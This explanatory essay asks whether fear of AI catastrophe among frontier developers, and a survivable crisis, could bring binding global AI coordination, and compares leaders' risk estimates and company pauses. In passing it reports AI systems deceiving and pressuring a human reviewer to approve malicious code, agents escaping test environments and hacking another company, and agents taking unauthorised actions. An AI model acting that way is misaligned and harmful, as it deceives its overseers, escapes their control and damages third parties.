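# Fear of AI catastrophe in Silicon Valley, and whether a severe crisis would bring global coordination

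## The question and the terms it uses

Global AI governance is the attempt to agree on international rules for how companies and states build and use artificial intelligence. Most efforts so far involve transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and very few limit what the most advanced developers may build. People who want stronger rules disagree about what could bring them about, and some expect governments to cooperate only after a disaster.

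*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 by the London think tank Chatham House, defends a careful version of the expectation that a severe crisis would bring global coordination. The paper judges that rivalry between countries and between companies makes binding coordination close to impossible for now. It argues that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious for governments and companies to ignore, and that a crisis could make them so. Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis, and they call their approach "explicitly second-best". They would prefer countries to agree on rules in advance, but since that looks out of reach, they argue that governments should prepare to use a crisis well if it comes.

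Timothy Garton Ash, a British historian writing from Silicon Valley, answered in August that even this is too optimistic (*Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, Garton Ash 2026). He credits the paper with "salutary realism" but fears that even an AI disaster as shocking as the atomic bombing of Hiroshima would not bring people together enough to deal with the danger. In his view, the companies' competition for profit and the competition for power between the United States and China stand in the way.

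Wilkinson and colleagues and Garton Ash disagree less than the word "optimistic" suggests. Wilkinson and colleagues hold that a crisis may be necessary, and that it could be enough if governments have prepared. They cite Covid-19 as a global crisis that left few lasting mechanisms for cooperation. Garton Ash does not dispute that a crisis would be needed, but he doubts it would be enough. They disagree mostly about how often, and in what circumstances, fear leads to agreement, and history offers some evidence on that.

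A third position is that the world cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima. Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, wrote this in July 2026, noting that nuclear agreements came only after the bombing, according to The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*. Cooper and the Chatham House researchers want the same thing but disagree on whether it is feasible. By contrast, one unnamed chief executive of an AI company reportedly hopes for a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, believing that nothing less would make governments act.

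### Who builds frontier AI

A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known American ones, and their main foreign rivals are Chinese. They all depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and a handful of cloud companies run the data centres. Chatham House puts private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and China's expected AI investment for 2025 at $98 billion. Together, the two countries outspend the rest of the world. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute when it was set up in 2023, which is less than the major companies spend in a week.

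This is why American and Chinese choices matter more than anyone else's. A strict treaty signed by every other country would still not cover most of the systems that people worry about. Yet both powers have reasons to stay out. In March 2026, before that summer's AI incidents, Wilkinson and colleagues judged that Washington gains little from an international promise because it can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, and that Beijing cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Other governments mostly look on, and Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, counts this among the costs of the rivalry.

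### Risks and estimates

*Catastrophic risk* means the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the collapse of vital systems, whether or not humanity recovers. For example, a small group could use AI to engineer a pathogen that overwhelms hospitals around the world. *Existential risk* is a narrower term for the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. An AI system permanently taking over the infrastructure people depend on would fall under existential risk even if most people survived.

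People often blur catastrophe and extinction. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The security technologist Bruce Schneier signed it, but later explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had been thinking about the comparison with pandemics and nuclear weapons, and should have paid attention to the word "extinction". His signature was therefore evidence of concern about catastrophe, but poor evidence that he believed in extinction.

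*p(doom)* is a person's informal estimate of the probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable disaster. Garton Ash reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped found modern AI, put his at 50% because he has no idea how to work out the true number. According to *The Perfect Apocalypse* (Bryant, 2026), Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because only Hubinger's has a deadline and Hinton's is closer to an admission of ignorance than to a forecast. Garton Ash declines to give a p(doom) but puts the chance of some AI disaster, a much broader class of events, above 90%.

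### How AI systems go wrong

*Misalignment* is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended. Garton Ash describes a case from testing by Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). Anthropic's model Mythos tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake online identities to pressure a human reviewer into approving it.

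*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. If a model copied itself onto computers that its developer did not run, switching off the original would not stop the copies. People can also lose control more slowly. PauseAI, a campaign group, quotes a House of Lords Library briefing on "passive loss of control", in which people stop exercising proper control themselves. A government would lose control this way if it let AI systems run its power grid for so long that no engineer remembered how to run it.

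*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems design and train their successors, so that progress speeds itself up. For example, one model might design a better training method in six months, and the model trained that way might find the next improvement in three. Many of the people Garton Ash met in Silicon Valley expect this acceleration within a couple of years. It matters to the question of crises because it would shorten the time between a first alarm and the point where alarms no longer help.

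### Incidents, crises and warning shots

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, harm. In July 2026, for example, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the sealed environments meant to contain them and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A warning on its own is not an incident. But the monitor of AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, a club of mostly wealthy countries, includes some entries that record only a politician's concern about future harm, such as *UK Foreign Secretary Warns of Catastrophic AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). Counts of "AI incidents" can therefore mislead readers who don't check what was counted.

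A *crisis* is an event, such as the banking collapse of 2008, that is so grave and urgent that governments must respond at the highest level. Wilkinson and colleagues describe several that AI might cause. In one, an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target and sets off a conflict. In another, the main AI providers fail at the same time, stopping banks, hospitals and food deliveries. Whether an incident counts as a crisis is partly a political matter. Wilkinson and colleagues note that how leaders describe an event affects whether others see it as an isolated failure or a common threat.

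A *warning shot* is a survivable incident or crisis that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. For example, an AI agent might spread through a hospital network and be shut down by engineers within a day. This would be a warning shot if investigators found that a slightly better agent could have done the same to a national power grid, and could not have been shut down. An accident that reveals nothing about worse dangers is not a warning shot, however severe it is.

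### Four grades of coordination

*Coordination* here means that states adjust their policies to one another. It comes in degrees, and much of the argument over whether past crises produced it arises because writers have different degrees in mind.

| Grade | What states do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parallel national action | Each government changes its own rules and promises nothing to the others | After the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks |
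| 2. Joint declaration | States announce common aims without legal duties | The Bletchley Declaration on AI safety of 2023, which the United States and China both joined |
| 3. Binding agreement | States accept duties under international law | The nuclear safety conventions that followed the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 |
| 4. Binding agreement with verification | States also accept checks on whether they comply | The US–Soviet treaty of 1987 on intermediate-range missiles, under which each side's inspectors visited the other's sites |

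The scale measures the form of an outcome, which is an imperfect guide to its effect. Basel III, the set of bank capital standards that followed the financial crisis, would score low because it is not a treaty, but most major financial centres follow it, including China and the United States. It might change more than a binding convention that nobody enforces.

### The argument in five premises

Neither Garton Ash nor the Chatham House researchers lay out the expectation step by step. Spelled out, it looks like this:

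1. The people who build frontier AI believe that it could cause a catastrophe.
2. A crisis that humanity can survive comes before one that it cannot reverse.
3. Governments and the public correctly understand what happened and what larger danger it points to.
4. That understanding changes what the major powers want.
5. The powers can then reach an agreement that works and lasts.

The outcome does not strictly depend on the builders' belief, because governments could unite after a disaster that no engineer had feared. The belief matters as testimony, since the companies hold most of the information about what their systems can do and how they fail. The other four premises form a chain, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each of those four an 80% chance, assuming that the steps before it hold, should give the whole chain about 41%, which makes the conclusion less likely than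 not even though each step is likely.

Signs that the warnings serve some other purpose would count against the claim that the builders mean what they say. The science writer Philip Ball makes roughly this case in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, where he calls the extinction story one that the AI industry itself has imposed. The builders' conduct is also evidence, because people who fear a product and still hurry to build it owe an explanation. The claim is also weaker if many of them fear something more distant than their words suggest. Schneier quotes three other researchers who thought that most signatories of the 2023 statement expected runaway AI to be "a way off yet".

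The hope for a survivable crisis fails if humanity cannot recover from the first serious AI failure. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, wants governments to ban superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, before anyone builds it. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he describes it as a graver threat than nuclear war. On that view, governments cannot wait to learn from a disaster. The hope could also fail if damage accumulated without any single event to react to. *Today's AI Threat*, published by Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), likens AI to nuclear winter, the slow cooling that could follow a nuclear exchange, rather than to the sudden blast. Garton Ash's figure of 90% concerns whether some disaster happens and leaves open whether it would come before one from which humanity could not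 recover.

If governments never agreed on the causes of comparable events, or agreed and were wrong, that would count against expecting them to understand a crisis correctly. Observers can blame the Hugging Face intrusion on the agents, the company that trained them or the target's security, and each diagnosis leads to a different remedy. If the system belongs to a rival country, they can also suspect sabotage. Ferguson (2026), a historian, doubts in *AIpocalypse Now* that alarm improves judgement, writing that once everyone is talking about an issue, the probability of a rational decision usually drops to zero.

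Garton Ash's objection applies most strongly to the premise about what the powers want. A government may fully understand a disaster and still conclude that it must get ahead, so that the next dangerous system is at least its own. Cases in which frightened states sped up would count against the premise, as would disasters that hurt one rival and left the other stronger. One of the conditions Wilkinson and colleagues attach to this premise is that the harm falls on all the major powers alike.

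Evidence against global agreement would be pacts that stayed vague, that nobody could check or that lapsed once attention moved on. Wilkinson and colleagues point to the Pandemic Agreement that followed Covid-19, in which guidance on critical matters such as fair access to vaccines is missing or not binding. Singer (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain* that the two countries can cooperate without trust or consensus, and that a grand bargain may be too ambitious. How much agreement is enough probably depends on the danger. Both governments have their own reasons to keep terrorists from using AI to make weapons, so parallel national action could do much to reduce that risk. But if each fears that the other is secretly training a system that nobody could stop, a promise without inspections would give neither much reason to slow down.

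## What the people who lead frontier AI say about catastrophe

In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That July he said that AI would most likely end the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Asked in October 2025 whether he still thought superintelligence was the greatest threat to mankind, he answered "Yes." All three remarks appear, with their dates, in a collection kept by the campaign group ControlAI.

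A campaign group's collection of AI leaders' statements mostly leaves out their enthusiasm. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, Altman said that the singularity, the point at which AI progress outruns human prediction, would be "awesome for the world", according to ABC7 News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*. By September he was describing two ways AI could go "very badly", according to Scribner's (2026) *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*: people could lose control of it, or one person, company or country could use it to gain enormous power over everyone else. Governments have a reason to slow down if they fear losing control of their own systems, but a reason to hurry if they fear a rival's power.

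In September, an interviewer asked Sam Altman about a 10% chance of extinction. He replied that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, but he called even a 10% risk by the end of the decade unacceptable, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). He also said that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

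In May 2023 Altman signed a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Bill Gates signed it too. The signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but gave no probability, date or remedy, so people could sign while disagreeing about all of these. Some readers overstated what they had signed. Fortune (2023), for example, reported that Altman had signed a statement that AI "is as dangerous as nuclear war", but the signatories made no such claim about the size of the danger.

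The best-known percentage comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In October 2023 he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong", on a civilisational scale, at between 10 and 25%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a part of his sentence that is usually left out, in which he adds the risk of something going wrong with the model itself to the risk of something going wrong with people, organisations or nation states. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* presented the figure as the chance that AI "wipes away our species", though a catastrophe of that size could leave most people alive. In September 2025 Amodei gave an even vaguer estimate, a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". In January 2026 he said that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023.

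Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has said since 2014 that AI is probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In February 2025 he gave an 80% chance of a good outcome and "only 20% chance of annihilation". A month later Senator Ted Cruz asked him how likely it was that killer robots would annihilate humanity. Musk said "20% likely, maybe 10%", within five to ten years. He halved the estimate as he gave it, so he probably hadn't calculated it.

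Hassabis is more restrained, and ControlAI's quotations from him include no percentage. In October 2023 he said that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, and that it could not afford the same long delay in coordinating a response. In February 2025 he said it "seems insane" to think there is nothing to worry about.

Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the risk from AI changes from interview to interview. Journalists usually give it as 10 to 20%, which Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) describes as the chance of a catastrophe and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes as the chance of extinction. But in June 2024 Hinton said that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%, and that he did not say so because other people thought it was lower. The lower figure is probably his own view adjusted for his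 colleagues' opinions, so averaging it with their estimates would count those opinions twice.

Among the chief executives, Sundar Pichai of Google has come closest to predicting that danger will bring people together. In June 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", but he was optimistic because if p(doom) is high, then "at some point, all of humanity is aligned" in wanting to prevent it. He called this effect "self-modulating". More danger would produce more effort, which would reduce the danger. But people respond to the danger they perceive, so the effort would come too late if the risk rose without visible signs or faster than governments could negotiate. Pichai's remark also leaves open what would make humanity see the risk, though a disaster is the obvious candidate.

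### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). He said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit to fear in private.

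Several of Coxon's colleagues, who unlike outsiders can check what executives say in private, backed him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes two of them. Evan Hubinger, who gave the estimate of over 10% within a decade, wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

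These are all safety researchers, and people who fear AI are more likely to choose that work. Their agreement is therefore good evidence of what safety teams think, but weaker evidence of what the engineers who make models more capable think. It is harder to discount Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for this reason. He had just written that "extreme caution" was needed and that he was concerned nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

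In the same week Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the board of the non-profit that appoints the company's directors. The OpenAI Foundation also gave him a seat on its Safety and Security Committee. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* contains the fullest argument that anyone close to a frontier company made that month. It runs roughly as follows:

- AI systems may soon do all the work of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that this could be possible within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years.
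- Each improvement would then give developers more and better automated researchers. Within six months, the field could make more progress in algorithms than in nearly a decade since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.
- Developers train AI agents by rewarding them for results. An agent trained this way could learn to undermine human control and hide its tracks if that brought more reward, and Christiano reads the recent incidents as evidence that this is a practical problem.
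- Faster progress would make such failures both harder to prevent and more damaging. If developers built superintelligence without better alignment, he expects that people would permanently lose control of it, and then "most people could die".

Christiano put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said the numbers convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and that he has no model that could produce precise ones. His argument depends heavily on the second step, and he concedes that the evidence for it is very uncertain.

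More than 100 million people saw Coxon's posts within days. A nearly identical warning that Jan Leike published when he left OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and one that Mrinank Sharma published when he left Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in two days. Politicians also reacted faster than they had to any earlier warning, including the July letter from AI company employees on pacing. Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. In an American poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. But in another poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

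Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument was better than the earlier ones. By September many Americans already resented the industry, and in polls 71% or more opposed having a data centre nearby. He also cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right. It does suggest that alarm about AI can reach senators without anyone dying first, if the public is already receptive.

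Some critics saw Hubinger's post as marketing for Anthropic, which was weeks away from a stock market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion. Others thought the companies wanted regulation that would protect them from competitors. These motives cannot explain why Altman and Musk were saying similar things in 2014 and 2015, when neither had an AI company to promote, but they could explain why a company tolerates, or even welcomes, such talk today.

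### The remark about Chernobyl

The story about the unnamed chief executive and Chernobyl comes from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote a leading textbook on AI. In NDTV's *“Chernobyl-Scale Disaster” Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, which covers a summit in New Delhi in early 2026, he says that nearly all the leading chief executives have admitted an enormous risk to humanity. He says they tell him privately "I wish I could stop", but only Amodei has said so publicly. According to Russell, one of them thought the scenarios so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate.

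Russell was more guarded with the news agency AFP, also in New Delhi that February. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, quotes him as saying that each of the main chief executives, "I believe, wants to disarm", but that none can do it alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief executive. The article does not mention Chernobyl. The two accounts are compatible, but here Russell gives his own belief about the executives, while in the other he reports what they told him.

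In Russell's telling, the remark is closer to a ranking than a wish for disaster, since the speaker considers a Chernobyl better than the alternatives he or she thinks likely. Because the speaker is unnamed, nobody can ask how seriously he or she meant it, or whether the view has changed. Russell also has a stake in the story. He campaigns for regulation, and NDTV attributes to him the same belief that only such a disaster would jolt world leaders into action. The remark is decent evidence that at least one executive has entertained the idea, and Pichai has said something milder in public. But it is no evidence that the idea is correct, because running an AI company gives a person no special knowledge of how governments behave after disasters. "Regulate" may also mean only that each government tightens its own rules, which falls well short of an agreement between them.

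### Those who disagree

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the risk that range from below 0.01%, given by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, to 99.9%, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Both men know the field well, so the almost 10,000-fold gap must come more from their assumptions than from their information.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI system could have dangerous aims at all. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that the fear of AI deciding to kill people is a category error, since software has no evolved drives and wants nothing. Christiano's point about reward answers this directly, because on his account an agent needs no drives, only training that rewards breaking the rules. In the Hugging Face intrusion three years later, agents did something harmful that nobody had asked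 them to do, which partly supports Christiano but does not show that they would seek lasting power.

Others doubt that AI will advance so quickly. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that can propose and test changes to itself, including changes that make it better at changing itself. It notes that such results do not by themselves demonstrate "a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence". Someone who expects slow progress can accept most of the argument about reward and still think developers will have time to fix the problem.

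The industry's record of false alarms is another reason for doubt. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. A missed date should lower trust in whoever gave it, but it is weaker evidence about whether the danger is real. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, expects much of what Hinton expects but is less troubled by it. In 2023 he said that people should "prepare for, but not fear" the succession from humanity to AI.

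*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. This unfamiliarity could explain some low estimates of existential risk. But the people who study those concepts most closely may do so because they were already worried, so their high estimates may also be biased.

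### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey to ask researchers for a probability of catastrophe dates from 2023. It was the third such poll by the group AI Impacts since 2016, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Of the 2,778 respondents, 1,321 answered a version of the question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. Scientific American's article objects that the framing of such questions encourages alarm. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

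AI researchers gave calmer answers when a University College London team asked them a different kind of question. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report that, of more than 4,000 researchers surveyed, 54% thought that AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two roughly equal, and 9% thought the risks greater. The team also asked "What worries you most about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team members conclude that researchers are mostly not concerned about an existential threat. That may go too far, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could easily worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Although the paper is dated 2026, the team did the fieldwork in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models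 arrived, as Tech Brew (2025) pointed out.

More recent evidence covers AI researchers' views on policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of those surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This suggests that concern extends well beyond campaigners, but it does not show how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was. Someone could want a slowdown because they see a 1% risk of extinction or because they worry about jobs.

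In the same month, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reported how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from much the same human writing, so their answers should not be counted as 241 more expert opinions. The comparison is more useful for showing how dated the human data is. In late 2026, Kauk's benchmark for human opinion was still a survey from 2023, before the systems that now alarm people existed.

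### Why the numbers do not average

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* gives two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70%. Their definitions differ from each other's and from those of the chief executives, though newspapers and campaigners often list all the estimates together as if they measured the same thing.

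| Source | Figure | Outcome | Period | Assumed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' median, 2023 | 5% | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None given | None given |
| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, including human misuse | None given | None given |
| Musk, March 2025 | 10–20% | Annihilation | 5–10 years | None given |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | Death of all humans | 10 years | None given |
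| Christiano, September 2026 | 4%; 15% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | Whatever he expects to happen |
| Irving | About 50% | Extinction | None given | None given |
| Williams, 2026 | 70% | Extinction | 3 years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

Musk and Christiano both gave estimates of 20%, but for different outcomes. Musk's was a "20% chance of annihilation". *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano told an audience there was a real possibility, "maybe 20 percent", that within a year misaligned AI would stop them from going about life normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of "collateral damage". If an AI agent disabled a country's power grid for a month and everyone survived, Christiano's prediction could come true while Musk's would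 not. In September Christiano had put the risk over the next year at 4%. He may have become much more worried in two months, or he may have been counting milder outcomes in November.

Converting two estimates to the same time span can reverse their order. Christiano's 4% is lower than Hubinger's 10%, but it covers one year and Hubinger's covers ten. A constant risk of 4% a year adds up to about 34% over a decade, while 10% over a decade is about 1% a year. Because Hubinger said "more than" 10% and nobody thinks the risk is constant, this conversion doesn't establish which of them is more pessimistic.

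The speakers also select themselves. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience how likely AI was to cause extinction or severe disempowerment. The median answer was between 40 and 60%, compared with 5% among researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend. People who volunteer a p(doom) in interviews are probably no more typical of their profession.

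A more basic objection is that quoting one number treats the outcome as fixed, when it depends on what people do. Christiano said in November that an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers took the fastest and easiest route. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that without much international coordination, extinction would be more likely than not. Both estimates assume that people make a particular choice. An overall estimate hides that assumption by combining a view of the technology with a guess about politics.

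Suppose two people agree that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 50% if governments do nothing and 10% if they coordinate. The first thinks there is a 25% chance of coordination, which makes the overall risk 40%. The second thinks there is a 75% chance, which makes it 20%. They disagree only about what governments will do, but someone who heard only the totals would think they disagreed about AI.

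## Whether their conduct matches their stated fears

Executives risk little by saying that AI might kill everyone, so their actions are better evidence of their beliefs. A *costly signal* is a sacrifice or risk that someone who did not hold the belief would be unlikely to accept. For example, a person who drives their children across a bridge gives better evidence that they trust it than a person who only calls it safe.

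The size of a sacrifice only partly determines how strongly it signals fear, because an unworried person may have other reasons to make it. Suppose a company that fears catastrophe has a 60% chance of delaying a new model, and a company that does not has a 30% chance. Seeing a delay should then double the odds that the company is afraid. If the unworried company also had a 60% chance of delaying, perhaps to impress customers, the delay would be no evidence of fear, however large the sacrifice.

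### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It later had 1,386 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, which means deliberately slowing it without stopping it.

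The signatories do not ask any company to slow down now, promise to slow their own work, or suggest a limit or a date. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They want to be able to slow down later, with a third party's backing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks most of them want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents do. They want to avoid the far greater speed that automated research might bring.

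Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so an OpenAI engineer risked little by signing it. The letter is better evidence of how widely the concern is shared than of whether signatories would take risks to act on it. The warnings of that September came mostly from safety researchers, whereas the July signatories include OpenAI's chief research officer and others whose job is to make models more capable.

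### What Anthropic and OpenAI have given up

Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He had since changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face intrusion had shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's computing and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

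He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

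*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed itself only to the first, and that Altman said OpenAI would match it. This is fairly good evidence that the companies' warnings are sincere, because a company whose warnings were insincere would have reason to keep such witnesses out.

On 30 November Amodei announced measures that affect Anthropic's models directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he says that the company has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He says no incident prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training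 each frontier model before using that model to improve later ones.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors apparently expected the delay to do little harm, or thought a careful company would face fewer lawsuits and rules. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the company had raised $81 billion in the largest flotation on record less than two weeks earlier. The announcement therefore could no longer lower the price Anthropic got for those shares.

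There are also ordinary reasons for a delay. Amodei says the time is mainly for improving alignment and protecting the model's weights, and any company would want to stop thieves from copying its most valuable asset. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. The halt on releases may cost Anthropic more than the pretraining pause, because customers cannot pay for an unreleased model, but the cost depends on how long the halt lasts.

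OpenAI also paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). It paused again in September after an agent escaped another test environment, "at a real competitive cost", as quoted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic paused some training after its model Claude took unauthorised actions, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026). These pauses set the companies back, but they are weak evidence of a belief in catastrophe, because any firm whose software had just broken into another company would stop to fix it.

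Individuals have given up more, relative to what they have. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later dropped the threat to his shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic about ten weeks before it went public. Such choices are hard to explain unless the people who made them believed what they said, but they are evidence only about those who left, and most of their colleagues stayed.

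In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay urging more people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. Amodei's case for staying is what he calls the "race to the top", in which a company with good practices attracts the best recruits and its rivals copy those practices to compete. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. If the most worried staff left, this pressure would weaken, and less worried people would make the decisions. But skilled people who stay also help their company move faster, whatever their reasons.

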